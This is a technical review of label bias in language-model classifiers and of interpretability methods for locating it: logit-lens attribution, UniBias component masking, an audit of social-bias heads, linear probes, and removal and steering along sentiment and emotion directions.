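The result for batch calibration differs sharply from the 45 repairs out of 45 in the label-collapse study. One possible reason is that the mean is a poor cutoff when a few margins are extreme. If nine texts have a margin of 5 and one has a margin of −5, the mean is 4, and subtracting it leaves nine of the ten texts positive.

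Adding similar extracts to the prompt worked better. For each extract, the researchers retrieved the three most similar ones with known labels. None of the eight combinations that used this method was flagged before calibration. The retrieved extracts may have reduced the bias, but they also gave the model evidence about the correct answer, which calibration cannot do.

The direction of the bias also varied between datasets. Without retrieved cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 92% and 86% of the extracts anomalous in two datasets, but only 11% and 18% in the other two. Across all four, the share was 52%, close to the true 50%, because the opposite errors canceled out. A single offset estimated from the combined data would therefore have been almost zero and would not have corrected the bias in any of the datasets.

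## Tracing label bias to attention heads and neurons

An offset measured at the output doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute each hidden state by adding the outputs of many components. Researchers can therefore split the margin into contributions from individual components and look for those that push toward the same label regardless of the text.

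### How the margin splits into contributions

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the hidden state rather than replacing it. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the label, the final hidden state is

x = e + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all feed-forward outputs)

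where e is the token's initial vector. A feed-forward output is itself a sum over neurons:

feed-forward output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each neuron has a value vector v, which is fixed after training, and a coefficient m, which depends on the text.

To calculate a word's logit, the model takes the dot product of x with that word's output vector (it multiplies matching numbers and adds the results). The same calculation on the output of a single head or neuron gives its push toward each label word. Researchers call this the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. If u₊ and u₋ are the output vectors for "positive" and "negative", a component with output a adds this amount to the margin:

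a · (u₊ − u₋)

Suppose hidden states have two numbers, u₊ is (2, 1), and u₋ is (0, 2). A neuron with value vector (0.5, 0.25) and coefficient 2 outputs (1, 0.5). It adds 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the logit of "positive" and 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the logit of "negative", so it raises the margin by 1.5. A head that outputs (−0.1, 1.0) for a negative review and (0.6, 0.2) for a positive one changes the margin by −1.2 and +1.0, respectively.

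| Component | Negative review | Positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Head | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| Everything else | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Margin | +0.4 | +2.6 |

The head distinguishes the two reviews, but the neuron's constant push gives both the positive label. Without the neuron, the margins would be −1.1 and +1.1, and both labels would be right.

Real models also rescale x before they calculate the logits, which divides every contribution by the same number. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the sum on Qwen3-4B, an open model that they prompted to classify sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The contributions matched the model's own margin with an average error of 0.045. (Their margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one.)

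The sum is exact, but it attributes each contribution only to the last component in a chain. In Qwen3-4B, the heads in the last six layers directly supplied 0.66 of an average margin of 0.68. But when Gao and Gao changed the class of one example in the prompt, about 60% of the resulting change in the margin passed through twenty heads that feed those layers.

### How UniBias finds biased components

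*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to locate and remove label bias in this way. (A different group developed batch calibration.) The *UniBias* researchers first examined Llama-2 7B without any input text. Neurons have no coefficients in that case, so the researchers applied the logit lens to the value vectors alone. They kept the vectors for which a label word ranked among the ten highest-scoring words in the vocabulary, then added up each label's logits across those vectors.

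"Positive" had a higher total than "negative", and the model chose "positive" more often when it classified SST-2 sentences zero-shot. Both differences were larger with "good" and "bad" as the labels. With "satisfied" and "disappointed", the negative word had the higher total and the model chose it more often.

With only three label pairs, totals unrelated to the model's behavior would have a one in eight chance of matching its direction every time. The totals also weight every selected neuron equally, even though some may have coefficients near zero on actual reviews. In Llama models, a coefficient can also be negative, which reverses the neuron's effect.

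To find the biased components for a particular prompt, the method runs a set of texts through the model and applies three criteria to each neuron and head:

1. Relatedness: the component's logits for the label words have a high sum.
2. Bias: these logits favor some labels over others.
3. Low variance: the contribution hardly changes from text to text. For a neuron, the measure is the standard deviation of its coefficient divided by the mean.

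The formula that Zhou and colleagues print for the second criterion can't work as written. For *c* labels, it averages each logit's deviation from the mean logit:

bias = (1/c) × sum over labels of (logit of the label − mean logit)

This formula always gives zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. For a component with logits of 3 and 1, the deviations are +1 and −1, which average zero, the same result as for logits of 2 and 2. The accompanying text describes a measure that grows as the logits become less equal, which would require absolute or squared deviations. Anyone reproducing the method should take the measure from the released code instead of the formula.

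UniBias then masks the components that meet all three criteria, setting their contributions to zero. Each criterion has a threshold. The researchers try many combinations of thresholds and keep the one that makes the average label logits most equal. Many combinations select the same components. On SST-2, 80 combinations of neuron thresholds produced only four different sets of neurons.

The search uses 20 labeled texts per class. The labels only ensure that each class is equally represented. On balanced datasets, about 40 unlabeled texts per class worked about as well. But like batch calibration, the search can go wrong if one class is much more common than another.

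### Results against calibration

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets covering sentiment, topics, natural language inference, reasoning and word meaning. The prompts contained one example per class, and the results are averages over five choices of examples. The table gives accuracy in percent. Domain-context calibration replaces the empty input with random words from the task's own texts. Prototypical calibration groups texts by their label probabilities and assigns a label to each group.

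| Correction | SST-2 (7B) | Five-point sentiment (7B) | All 12 datasets (7B) | All 12 datasets (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 47.0 | 67.1 | 72.5 |
| Contextual calibration | 92.2 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Domain-context calibration | 94.2 | 51.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| Prototypical calibration | 93.9 | 55.4 | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| UniBias | 94.5 | 53.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |

UniBias had the highest average for both versions of Llama-2. With the 7B model, it was the best method on six datasets and tied for best on two. It also made the 7B model less sensitive to the prompt. Changing the choice, order or format of the examples moved accuracy by 8 to 26 points without UniBias and by less than 4 points with it. The comparison did not include batch calibration, which had repaired far more collapsed prompts than contextual calibration.

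The low-variance criterion selects components that add nearly the same amount to a label's score for every text. Masking one should therefore be equivalent to subtracting a constant, as most calibration methods do, so it should not do better than subtracting the best possible constant. This fits the result on SST-2, where UniBias led domain-context calibration by only 0.4 points. But on COPA, a test of cause and effect, UniBias led the next best method by 6.4 points with the 13B model. Either calibration estimated the constants badly or masking also changed what later layers computed. COPA's test set has only 100 questions, so chance may explain part of the gap.

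Accuracy also doesn't reliably show where the bias is. On SST-2, masking only the neurons and masking only the heads each raised accuracy to 94.2%, nearly the full gain. Each set may still contain only part of the bias, because a range of cutoffs can give the same accuracy. On five-point sentiment, masking the heads raised accuracy from 47.0% to 52.7%, while masking the neurons raised it to only 47.1%.

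### Heads that cause or counteract recency bias

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the source of recency bias. They gave Llama-2 7B a prompt with one positive and one negative example and tested it on 40 review sentences, half from each class. Head 29 in layer 16 paid much more attention to the last example regardless of the sentence's true label, even when the researchers swapped the examples. It also promoted the label words unevenly.

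Head 19 in the same layer divided its attention about evenly on average, but it usually gave more to the example with the correct label. Choosing the label of whichever example received more attention would have classified 35 of the 40 sentences correctly. A head that attended at random would do at least this well about 7 times in 10 million, so luck is an unlikely explanation even if the researchers picked the best of the model's 1,024 heads.

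In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found about 90 "reader" attention heads, which compare the new sentence with the examples and copy the labels of similar ones, but give extra weight to recent labels. They also found 24 "brake" heads that counteract this recency bias by pushing against the most recent label. Removing the brake heads raised the model's average margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for removing 24 random heads, but worsened its bias toward the last label.

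A brake head could easily meet UniBias's three criteria, because the last label in a fixed prompt is always the same and the head pushes against it on every text. Masking the head would make the recency bias worse. The threshold search might reject the mask because it unbalances the labels, but the criteria alone would not.

Label bias is usually spread across many heads. In Qwen3-4B, removing any single head changed the margin by at most 0.14. Removing 20 reader heads together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads hardly changed it. No head directly contributed more than 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads.

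A head that pushes strongly toward a label may be unnecessary for the bias. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models prompts in which all eight examples had the same label, such as "cat". Accuracy on texts that described dogs fell to 12% or less. In one model, Pythia-1B, Liu identified the two heads with the strongest direct push toward the repeated label. Setting their outputs to zero did not reduce the bias, and it lowered accuracy on prompts with balanced examples. But when Liu used activation patching to replace the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a balanced prompt, the model recovered 88% of the lost probability of the correct answer. Patching can succeed where removal fails because it also supplies a useful signal.

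The logit lens can also mislead when researchers apply it to whole hidden states, because the output vectors are suited to the last layer and may give inaccurate results for earlier ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu found that the middle layers favored the correct answer, "dog", nearly 100% of the time, even when every example was labeled "cat". Later layers switched to "cat". But Liu scored only texts whose correct answer was "dog", so a constant bias toward "dog" in the middle layers would produce the same result.

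### An audit of heads selected for social bias

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested whether DiffHeads, a method for finding social bias in attention heads, measures what it is meant to. DiffHeads asks a model to choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Picking a group counts as unfair, and declining to choose counts as fair. The method scores each head's contribution to both kinds of answer, then removes the heads that rank high for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

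Alam applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and first suspected that the scores reflected answer length, since refusals tend to be longer. To check this, Alam scored all the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness. Across heads, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Four more correlational checks also suggested that the scores reflected length.

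An experiment on Qwen then ruled out this explanation. Alam asked the same 60 questions with four prompts, one of which required a single short sentence and another a detailed explanation. Among the short answers, which averaged 10 tokens, length explained only 1% of the variance in the selected heads' score, but the score's correlation with unfairness was 0.69. Across all the answers, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance in the score, and the score did not rise or fall steadily with the prompts' typical answer length. The correlation with length had come from differences between prompts.

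Among the short answers, the unfair label coincided with the mention of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the labeling rule checks for those names. Heads that respond only to group names would therefore get much the same scores, so the result doesn't prove that the heads encode unfairness.

Removing the selected heads did not make either model fairer. Alam tested two versions of the selection on each model, using 80 new questions. In three of the four cases, the share of unfair answers rose by 1 to 11 percentage points. In the fourth, it fell from 71% to 58%, but Alam excluded this result because 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify.

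The audit selected heads using answers to only 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original work, so it might have missed a real effect. To test this, Alam also removed the heads that ranked high for refusals but not for unfair answers. In the main runs, 21 answers across the two models changed from fair to unfair and none changed from unfair to fair, so the experiment could detect at least some effects.

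### Which lessons apply to label bias

Alam remarks that the label bias in UniBias shares only the word "bias" with social bias, and two of the audit's problems do not apply to UniBias. UniBias measures each component at one position, just before the label, so answer length can't distort the scores. It also needs no judge to decide which answers are biased, because the uneven push toward the label words can be measured directly from the logits.

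Prompt dependence is also a problem for UniBias, which selects components for one prompt at a time and applies its low-variance criterion to different texts within that prompt. A head that always pushes toward "negative" may be biased toward that word or toward whichever label comes last. Some evidence suggests that the selected heads are not all specific to one prompt. When Zhou and colleagues masked the same eight heads, including head 29 from the recency example, on several tasks, accuracy was higher than without masking but lower than with the full method.

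Circularity is a smaller problem for UniBias than for DiffHeads. DiffHeads uses the same fairness label to select heads and to evaluate their removal, whereas UniBias selects components to balance predictions and then measures accuracy. Balance and accuracy are still related, since more balanced predictions are often more accurate when the test classes are equally common.

### Controls for removing components

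Showing that certain components cause a bias requires comparing them with random components. Zhou and colleagues compared masking with calibration but not with random masking. Some random masks would also balance the labels by chance, and UniBias keeps whichever candidate balances them best. A fair test would draw many random sets with the same number of components from the same layers, then use the same search to choose among them.

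A selected set needs to be compared with several random sets, because results can vary widely between them. In the audit, Alam drew ten random sets per model, and removing them from Qwen produced unfair shares from 64% to 100%, excluding one set that damaged the output too much. A selected set that was no better than random would still have a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of beating all ten. Drawing 19 sets lowers that chance to 5%. When there are few possible sets, researchers can test them all. Liu patched all 560 combinations of three of Pythia-1B's 16 attention layers. The average combination recovered 18% of the lost probability, and the three layers that Liu had identified ranked second.

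Researchers should test rival explanations by changing the prompt, because correlations can fit the wrong explanation, as they did in the audit. Suppose a head changes the margin by −0.8 on every text when the last example is negative. The researcher can then reverse the examples so that the last one is positive. If the change stays at −0.8, the head favors the word "negative". If it becomes +0.8, the head favors whichever label came last. A value in between suggests that the head has both biases.

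The third control is a check for damage, because some removals in the audit produced garbled text such as "People from the the north", which the labeling rule could count as fair. The unfair share also depends on how researchers count unusable answers. In the excluded Llama result, counting them as "not unfair" would lower the share from 58% to 40%.

Damage is harder to notice in a classifier that only compares two logits, because margins that are pure noise can still produce balanced labels. Researchers should therefore report recall for each class, the total probability the model assigns to the label words, and accuracy on an unrelated task.

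The values that replace a component's output can also cause damage. Gao and Gao kept 67 heads they had identified as important and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages from ordinary text. The model did no better than when they kept a random set of heads. When they used averages from similar prompts instead, a slightly larger set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin.

A finding of no effect also needs to be checked. Alam discarded two runs because the software had stopped masking the heads without warning, so the results looked the same as if the heads had no influence. Before interpreting later runs, Alam confirmed that masking changed the model's next-token probabilities. Masking heads with a known effect, such as those involved in refusals, is a stronger test because it checks the whole procedure from masking to scoring.

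## Whether sentiment is missing inside the model or misread at the output

When a classifier labels a positive review negative, its hidden states may not encode the review's sentiment, or they may encode it but the model misreads it when producing the label. Researchers try to distinguish these two cases by training linear probes on the hidden states and by removing directions from them.

### How to train a linear probe

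Training a linear probe for sentiment takes four steps:

1. Run labeled texts through the model without changing its weights, and record every token's hidden state at one layer.
2. Pool the hidden states into a single vector per text, for example by averaging over all tokens or keeping only the last one.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from this vector.
4. Measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen, then repeat for other layers.

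With two labels, the logistic regression calculates

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the pooled vector, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a text has two tokens with hidden states (3, 0) and (1, −2). Their average is (2, −1). If w is (0.8, 0.5) and b is −0.3, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69, so the probe answers "positive". The weights also define a direction: the farther a text's vector lies along w, the more positive the probe's answer.

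If a probe trained on a layer's activations predicts the right label for texts that the model misclassifies, the error may arise after that layer. But the probe may have learned the task by itself, or the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn without help from the hidden states. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such tags by memorizing them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

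selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Hidden states contain the identity of each word, which a probe needs to look up the word's random tag. High control accuracy can therefore reflect the hidden states as well as the probe.

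Control tasks are also hard to apply to whole texts. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. But if every movie review gets its own random label, no probe can do better than chance on new reviews. The control score is then always about 50%, so selectivity provides no information beyond accuracy.

For sentiment, a more useful comparison is a classifier that uses only the words in a text. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to distinguish ten emotions. The best linear probe was 63.6% accurate, compared with 54.6% for a classifier based on weighted word counts and 10% for chance. Using the hidden states therefore added 9 percentage points over word counts.

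### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

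| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed grammatical tag | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could detect where phrases begin, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers and no longer need it at the last one. The results for grammatical tags show why the random control matters. Removing the tag information lowered accuracy by 82 points, but removing 585 random directions also lowered it by 38.

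Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses the property.

### Probes against prompts in Llama models

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* provides the most direct comparison between what a model encodes and what it answers. It probes every layer of three instruction-tuned Llama models, using twelve types of probe and six pooling methods. It also prompts the same models zero-shot, with a few examples, and with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason before it answers. The table shows accuracy on SST-2.

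| Model | Zero-shot | A few examples | Chain of thought | Best probe | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.1% | 64.9% | 49.9% | 94.5% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 95.9% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4% | 93.3% | 91.7% | 96.1% | 3 |

In the smallest model, the zero-shot prompt gave the wrong answer for 27.9% of the sentences and the probe for only 5.5%. Even if the prompt also failed on every sentence the probe got wrong, the probe was right on at least 80% of the prompt's errors. For the 8B model, the two error rates differed by less than 3 points, so the model's answers already reflect most of the sentiment information a probe can find.

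Chain-of-thought prompting raised the 3B model's accuracy by 14 points, recovering most of the missing accuracy without a probe. This shows that the model could reach the right label through its ordinary output and that the zero-shot prompt caused part of the shortfall.

The comparison favors the probes in several ways. They learned from 6,920 labeled sentences, while the zero-shot prompt included no labeled examples, so some of their advantage may come from familiarity with the dataset. The 1B model's best probe was also non-linear, but linear probes on the last token still reached about 90% in the middle layers, 18 points above the prompt. That best probe was chosen from 1,152 combinations of layer, pooling and probe (16 × 6 × 12). Even if the researchers chose it using the test sentences, this could hardly have added more than a point or two, because chance moves a score on 1,821 sentences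 by only about half a point.

Wen and Tan (2026), in *Beyond Generative Decoding*, gave both methods the same labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes text, sound and video, to rate the sentiment of video clips from −3 to +3. One version wrote the score as text, and the other passed the last token's final hidden state to a small network that returned a number. The version that wrote text had more than twice the average error. Extra labels can't explain this difference, but training also changed each version's internal weights separately, so the result compares two ways of training a model, which is not quite the same as comparing two ways of reading the same hidden states.

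### Which layer and which tokens

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* concludes that positive and negative sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers. This holds for probes that use only the last token, which did best on SST-2 at layers 8, 13 and 14 in the three models. The pattern is less clear for probes that pool all the tokens. The 8B model's probe on the concatenated average, maximum and minimum over the tokens was 96.05% accurate at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of about one test sentence.

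A probe on an early layer may succeed by detecting words such as "dreadful" before the model has combined them with their context. The emotion results fit this explanation. On a dataset with six emotions, the 8B model was 44.6% accurate zero-shot, while a linear probe reached 86.9% at the first layer.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem with comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on grammatical tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points), because its hidden states made it easier for the probe to memorize individual words. The layer with the most accurate probe therefore may not be where a model computes sentiment. Sentences such as "The food is not poor" would be a better test, since a probe that only detects positive or negative words should fail on them.

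Interventions give firmer evidence for the middle layers. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied how ten models name the emotion in descriptions of personal events. In Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy stopped rising at layer 10 of 16. The researchers then replaced the last token's hidden states with those from a text about a different emotion. The replacement had no effect in early layers, but from about layer 10 onward the model usually answered with the other text's emotion.

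Tak and colleagues also found that the signal grew stronger over the last five tokens and peaked at the last, whereas the Llama study often got better results by pooling all the tokens. These findings don't conflict, because the emotion study didn't test averages over the whole text. Its prompts also ended where the model had to name the emotion, so information would be expected to collect there.

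The Llama study also used its probes as classifiers. It kept only the layers up to the chosen one and attached the probe to the shortened model. For SST-2, this reduced the 8B model to 3.5 billion parameters and the time per sentence from 37.7 to 5.3 milliseconds. Such a classifier doesn't output label words, so the model's preference for one of them no longer matters. But a fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder with only 418 million parameters, was equally accurate at 96.0%.

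### The sentiment neuron

The search for sentiment inside language models began in 2017, when Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever trained a neural network to predict the text of more than 80 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its neurons strongly indicated whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron.

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, later tested how much sentiment classification depended on the sentiment neuron. On movie reviews, classifiers were 91.8% accurate using all the neurons, 88.5% using only the sentiment neuron, and 91.9% using all the others. Most random sets of 100 neurons also did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

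The neuron was therefore a good indicator, but other neurons held the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier each time they deleted neurons, so each classifier could use the neurons that remained. This kind of test can show that information is redundant. To find out what an existing classifier relies on, researchers have to remove information without retraining the classifier.

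They also found that a single word can mislead a classifier that relies on the end of a text. When they added "Wonderful" to every test review, the accuracy of a classifier that used only the network's final state fell to 52.2%, while one that averaged over the whole review stayed at 89.1%.

### A sentiment direction

Later studies looked for directions, which can combine many neurons. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, started from short template reviews that differed only in words such as "incredible" and "horrible", and recorded the hidden states at the adjective. The simplest way to get a direction from these is

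direction = average state for positive adjectives − average state for negative adjectives

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, compared five methods, including this one and a linear probe. The five directions they found had cosine similarities with each other between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. So the result hardly depends on the method, although all five methods used the same templates.

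To test whether a model uses the direction, the researchers removed the differences between texts along it. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the average of h · d over the data, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · d)d + m d

If d = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and m = 0.5, then h · d = 2.0 and h′ = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.2). The new state has the average value along d and is otherwise unchanged.

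They applied this at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B, an open model, using movie reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. On longer reviews from IMDB, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%.

Part of the effect came from punctuation. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model evidently gathers the sentiment of the preceding words at the comma and uses it later. Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma with that of an average comma lowered accuracy by 19 points, compared with 18 for removing the direction alone. Nearly all the information at the commas that was useful for this task therefore lay along that direction.

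In short stories about characters who love or hate parties, the punctuation mattered more when the question was further from the statement. Changing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of changing the words before them when the question came soon after the statement, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text separated the two.

The direction reflects context as well as individual words. In "Don't doubt it", GPT-2 small's hidden state at "doubt" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side in later layers. This happened in at least 96% of 27 similar examples for each of the three methods in the 2024 version.

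These experiments show that the model's correct answers depend on the direction. They don't show where its wrong answers come from, because Tigges and colleagues left out the reviews the model misclassified. Measuring h · d on those reviews would help locate the error. If positive reviews that the model classifies as negative still lie on the positive side, the model has the right information and the error arises later.

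### How much models rely on one direction

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) repeated the removal test on newer models, using a direction found without sentiment labels. Radwan wrote roughly 50 short texts for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the hidden states within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 before and after removing this direction.

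| Model | Before | After | Average loss for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.1 points |

The averages for random directions come from only three directions per model, but the losses for the sentiment direction are far larger. The sentiment losses also vary widely between models. Llama may store sentiment along several directions, or the direction tested may fit its sentiment less well.

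The 50.5% figure may reflect label collapse rather than a loss of sentiment information. Radwan set the component along the direction to zero, whereas Tigges and colleagues set it to its average. If the average is far from zero, Radwan's method shifts the margin of every text by a similar amount. The model may then give almost every text the same label while still ranking the texts fairly well by sentiment. Recall for each class would show whether this happened.

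Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its hidden states. Radwan changed the sentiment of generated text this way in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen and Gemma models, even though removing the direction had its largest effect in a Qwen model. A direction can therefore be necessary for a model's answers even if adding it doesn't reliably control them.

Representing sentiment as a single direction is a simplification. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative accounts of the same event, written in the same tone or for the same audience. It separates the difference between their hidden states into a shared sentiment direction and a remainder that depends on how the text uses language. A probe trained only on movie reviews may miss this variation.

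### Emotion directions and fairer controls

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with them changed which activities the model said it preferred. To filter out patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers removed the main directions of variation in neutral text from the emotion directions, a step known as denoising.

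In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) asked whether such directions matter for sentiment classification. They used two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, and 7,417 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each labeled with one of eight emotions: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. Each emotion's direction runs from the average state for comments with the other seven emotions to the average state for comments with that emotion. They chose a layer by how well the directions distinguished emotions, without looking at sentiment accuracy.

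A text's positions along the eight emotion directions alone predicted its sentiment fairly well. On positive and negative tweets, probes that used only these eight numbers were 88.7% accurate for the smaller model and 90.7% for the larger one. Probes on the full hidden state reached 91.7% and 93.5%, and probes on random directions reached 53% to 54%. On SST-2, the eight-number probes were 81.9% and 79.1% accurate.

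Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 points for the same number of random directions. But this comparison is unfair, because hidden states vary more along some directions than others. In the smaller model, removing the emotion directions changed 4.7% of the hidden states' squared length, while removing random ones changed 0.8%.

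Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction β of the emotion component, choosing β for each text so that the change had the same energy as in the random control. Energy grows with the square of β, so the average energies imply a β of about √(0.77 / 4.66) = 0.41 for the smaller model. For the larger model, the energies were 8.10% and 0.35%, so β was about 0.21.

The table shows how many more points of accuracy the models lost than they did after random removal of equal energy. The researchers ran eight such comparisons, including the denoised versions. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the researchers applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for multiple tests.

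| Texts | Model | Extra loss | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.5B | 2.39 points | 0.002 |
| Tweets | 3B | 1.10 points | 0.042 |
| SST-2 | 0.5B | 0.66 points | 0.298 |
| SST-2 | 3B | 0.57 points | 0.110 |

All four effects on tweets, including the two denoised ones, were significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests, but none of the four on SST-2 were. Even on tweets, the evidence for the 3B model is weak, since a second correction method gave intervals that include zero. The directions may still be important even though the extra losses were small, because matching the energy made the control strict but limited the damage, leaving about four-fifths of the emotion component in place in the 3B model.

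The results also do not show that the models use emotion itself, because removing the emotion directions also removes much of the plain positive and negative sentiment. Together, the emotion directions contained 41% to 67% of a sentiment direction that the researchers calculated from labeled texts, compared with about 1% or less for random directions.

The steering results supported the same conclusion. The researchers averaged the four positive emotions, subtracted the average of the four negative ones, and added the result to the hidden states. This moved the margin more than any of 50 random directions did, but only after denoising. The sentiment direction itself always had the largest effect.

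### When moving the cutoff is enough

The same study contains a simpler experiment that says more about where errors arise. Khan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 14,186 labeled texts, with the model's own margin M as the only input. Such a classifier answers "positive" when wM + b is above zero. If w is positive, this is the same as

M > −b / w

so all it can do is move the cutoff. The researchers then added the eight emotion scores as further inputs, or random features for comparison.

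| Method | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.3% | 81.0% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| Refitted on the margin alone | 89.1% | 91.3% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Margin and emotion scores | 90.2% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| Margin and random features | 89.8% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 92.5% |

On SST-2, refitting raised the 3B model's accuracy from 80.96% to 91.34%, which eliminated more than half of its errors. Emotion scores added another 0.10 points, well within chance. The margin already ranked the sentences well, but the default cutoff at zero was in the wrong place. Khan and colleagues don't report the new cutoff or the recall for each class, so it is unclear whether the original model favored positive or negative.

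The 0.5B model had the opposite problem on tweets. Moving the cutoff did not improve accuracy, but the emotion scores raised it by 6.3 points, compared with only 1.1 for random features, so the hidden states contained information that the margin lacked.

The two cases show why a probe needs a third measurement between it and the model's answer:

| Model's answer | Refitted cutoff | Probe on hidden states | Likely fault |
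|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | Good | The cutoff, or a constant preference for one label |
| Poor | Poor | Good | Information is lost before the label scores |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Information is missing, hard for the probe to read, or the labels are unreliable |

A probe alone can't distinguish between the first two rows. The 22-point gap in Llama 3.2 1B could belong to either, and the Llama study did not refit the margin to find out which.

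The new cutoff also helped when Khan and colleagues applied it unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews, raising the 3B model's accuracy from 94.1% to 95.9%. But the 0.5B model's gain from the emotion scores shrank from 6.3 points on tweets to 0.5 points on Amazon reviews, so part of the larger gain may have been specific to tweets.

### An unexplained gap between two samples

One result complicates the misplaced-cutoff explanation. In the removal experiments, Khan and colleagues used two balanced samples of 600 texts from SST-2, with the same prompt and scoring. Before any removal, the 3B model was 91.0% accurate on the sample from the official validation data but only 81.7% on the sample from the training data. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, and it persisted in larger samples. Khan and colleagues do not explain it.

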